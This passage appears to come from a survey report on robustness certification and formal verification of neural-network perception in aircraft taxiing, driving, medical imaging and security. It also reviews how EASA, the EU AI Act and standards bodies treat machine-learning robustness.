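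Their result also depends on the test images, because the percentages are estimated from them. When the researchers tried to account for the sampling error, the calculation could not get past four steps in two hours. Lighting matters even more. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), TaxiNet judged a centered, straight-heading aircraft correctly in 964 bright images and mistook it for one turned to a particular side in 44. In dark images it was right 499 times and made this mistake 621 times, so a safety figure calculated from bright images would not be reliable at dusk.

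*SAVER* (2024) also found a failure under random noise. It added noise to every pixel and started the aircraft 5 meters from the centerline, at an angle of 10 degrees. The system had to bring the aircraft within 1 meter of the line after 100 meters of taxiing, with at least 90% probability, but it missed this target. The method needed only 381 simulated runs to show this with 99.9% confidence, because it treats the network as a black box. It covers random noise but not deliberate attacks.

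*GUARDIAN* (2026) comes closest to using a robustness certificate to keep a whole system safe. Suppose a network estimates that an aircraft is 2 meters left of the line, and a verifier proves that no attack within the radius could have moved this estimate by more than half a meter. A safety filter can then allow only steering that is safe for every position between 1.5 and 2.5 meters left of the line. A larger radius widens this range, so greater protection leads to more cautious steering rather than more wrong labels. In the simulation, an attack with a radius of 0.021 could push an aircraft without the filter out of the safe area.

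Reducing the number of inputs can also make proof possible. One benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* joins the network that steers the taxiing aircraft to an image generator. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that control how the picture looks. A verifier can cover whole ranges of these four numbers, which it could not do for 216,000 pixel values. But the proof applies only to pictures that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

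### Driving, medical imaging and security

Driving researchers have also studied the whole system. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) studied a simulated cruise control that uses one network to find the car ahead and another to find the lane. Rain and fog made both networks less accurate. The researchers collected 45 scenarios in which the car had become unsafe, then added a correction that estimates all the true situations that could have produced each reading. The controller acts on the most dangerous of these.

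The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios and made trips only 2.8% longer on average. It failed in the other 12 because the set of estimated situations did not always include the true one. The researchers had learned these sets from data and had no proof that they were complete. The longer trips are a much smaller drawback than the loss of accuracy in most certified networks, but the correction provides much weaker assurance than certification and was not designed for deliberate attacks.

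In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a more cautious version of the TaxiNet calculation in simulated driving, on an automatic brake that relies on an object detector. They replaced the single estimate of how often the detector misses an obstacle with a range wide enough to allow for limited test data and for differences between situations that the model treats as the same. They prove that, with high probability, the calculated chance of staying safe is no higher than the true chance.

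These are all research systems. For cars on the road, the best-documented case is the set of sign-recognition tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues. The cars' memory for signs may have helped them resist most of the attacks, but it is a safeguard outside the network and offers no guarantee. Because carmakers keep their software secret, outsiders cannot tell whether any of it includes a certified network.

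In medical imaging, the chest X-ray certificates of Dhar and colleagues come from experiments on stored images, and obtaining them lowers clean accuracy too much for a hospital to accept them without careful thought. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues examined is a working product, backed up by a team of analysts who checked the pages it could not classify confidently. Malware certificates based on deleting random bytes cover too few edits to replace such a backup.

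### Where proof has been practical

Proof has worked best in projects with small networks, few inputs and a clear statement of the right answer, such as the collision-avoidance networks. Networks that process camera images in cars and aircraft have so far met none of these conditions.

Formal verification is hard to scale, even for collision avoidance. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of verification methods in this field that found no tool was both complete and able to handle large problems. Defining the correct output can be just as hard. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, point out that formal tools are difficult to apply to perception because nobody can formally define what a person recognizes in an image, a difficulty that norm-based certificates avoid.

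An example from Ferreira and colleagues shows how much easier it is to ensure safety with a simpler sensor. To keep an industrial robot from hitting people, a laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a monitor stops the robot if that distance is shorter than the robot's braking distance. The monitor only compares two numbers, without identifying the obstacle. A car cannot rely on such a rule alone. It also needs a network to tell pedestrians from moving vehicles, and nobody can prove that the network will make no classification errors.

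For such systems, Ferreira and colleagues argue that checks before release are often not enough, and that developers should add monitors that run during operation. They also warn that adversarial examples are likely to fool general-purpose monitors. A certificate could help here if its radius were large enough and the system could compute it in time.

### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more detailed guidance on machine learning than most regulators. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) describes a risk-based approach in which a system needs more evidence the more harm it could do and the more people rely on it. EASA expects evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operating conditions, including robustness testing, checks on the training data and monitoring in use. It also warns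 that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough if the person has no workable role. The paper sets no minimum accuracy, radius or certified share.

The current version of EASA's Concept Paper, Issue 02, dates from March 2024 and covers systems that assist people or work under their oversight. EASA (2026) has since released a draft of Issue 03, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the person responsible may not be present. The comment period ended on August 12, 2026.

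In Issue 02, EASA wants a system in operation to indicate the confidence of its output, monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for, and record the results. A robustness certificate would not meet the first objective by itself, because a wrong answer can have a large certified radius. It also would not show that an input falls within the design conditions.

Christensen and colleagues also describe an objective in Issue 02 for developers to bound how much worse a network could do on new data than on its training data. According to the guidance, the bounds from statistical theory are usually too loose for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net meets this objective with a gap of zero, because its developers have checked every grid point. This is their own reading of the guidance, and their argument would not help a developer whose network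 works on images.

Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA says the specifications respond to the EU's AI Act and should keep safety at its current level. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. The US Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, is learning from individual applications before it writes general standards.

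A joint group from two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is also writing an industry standard under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* used the group's draft work to build a safety argument for the hybrid version of ACAS Xu. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming.

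Developers have fitted some machine-learning systems into the ordinary approval process. Aviation ranks software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers have shown that machine learning can meet the usual requirements up to level C, for example in a system that classifies runway signs. At levels A and B, the usual testing methods are not enough. A robustness certificate would be most valuable at these levels, where regulators would also demand the most from it.

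### Other laws and standards

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article lists backup plans as one way to achieve robustness, and includes adversarial examples among the attacks that providers should address where appropriate. It does not define the appropriate level or require proof.

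Article 15 allows a provider to choose either measure. A hospital system with high clean accuracy, tested robustness and a doctor reviewing its output could comply, and so could one with lower accuracy and certified robustness. The provider would have to justify the choice based on the system's intended use, much as in the break-even calculation.

Guidance for particular fields is no more specific about certificates. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices focuses on how well a device performs in its intended patients and on monitoring after release. The security risks it lists for manufacturers to consider include attacks that make a model misread its input. Under ISO/PAS 8800, an international document on AI in road vehicles, carmakers should present a reasoned safety case supported by evidence, but they set the target values themselves.

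Formal proof has a larger role in two technical documents. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, explains how to state and check a robustness property, but its users have to decide which radius is large enough. NIST AI 100-2, a guide to attacks and defenses from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists randomized smoothing and formal verification alongside adversarial training as the main defenses against adversarial examples. The guide is voluntary and sets no requirements.

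A lack of demand from regulators is weak evidence that certificates have little value, because regulators can hardly require a method that few applicants could use. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, published in April 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. They found concrete evidence that these methods can check a network's stability and robustness, but identified scaling them up as the main challenge. The network's output was used only for ground maintenance, where an error is less dangerous than in flight.

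EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a later research project, says that several areas still need research before there are efficient and practicable ways to meet the agency's objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet them. A developer with a small enough network could therefore already submit a certificate as evidence of robustness, but would also have to explain why the chosen radius matches a real hazard, because none of these texts specifies a radius.
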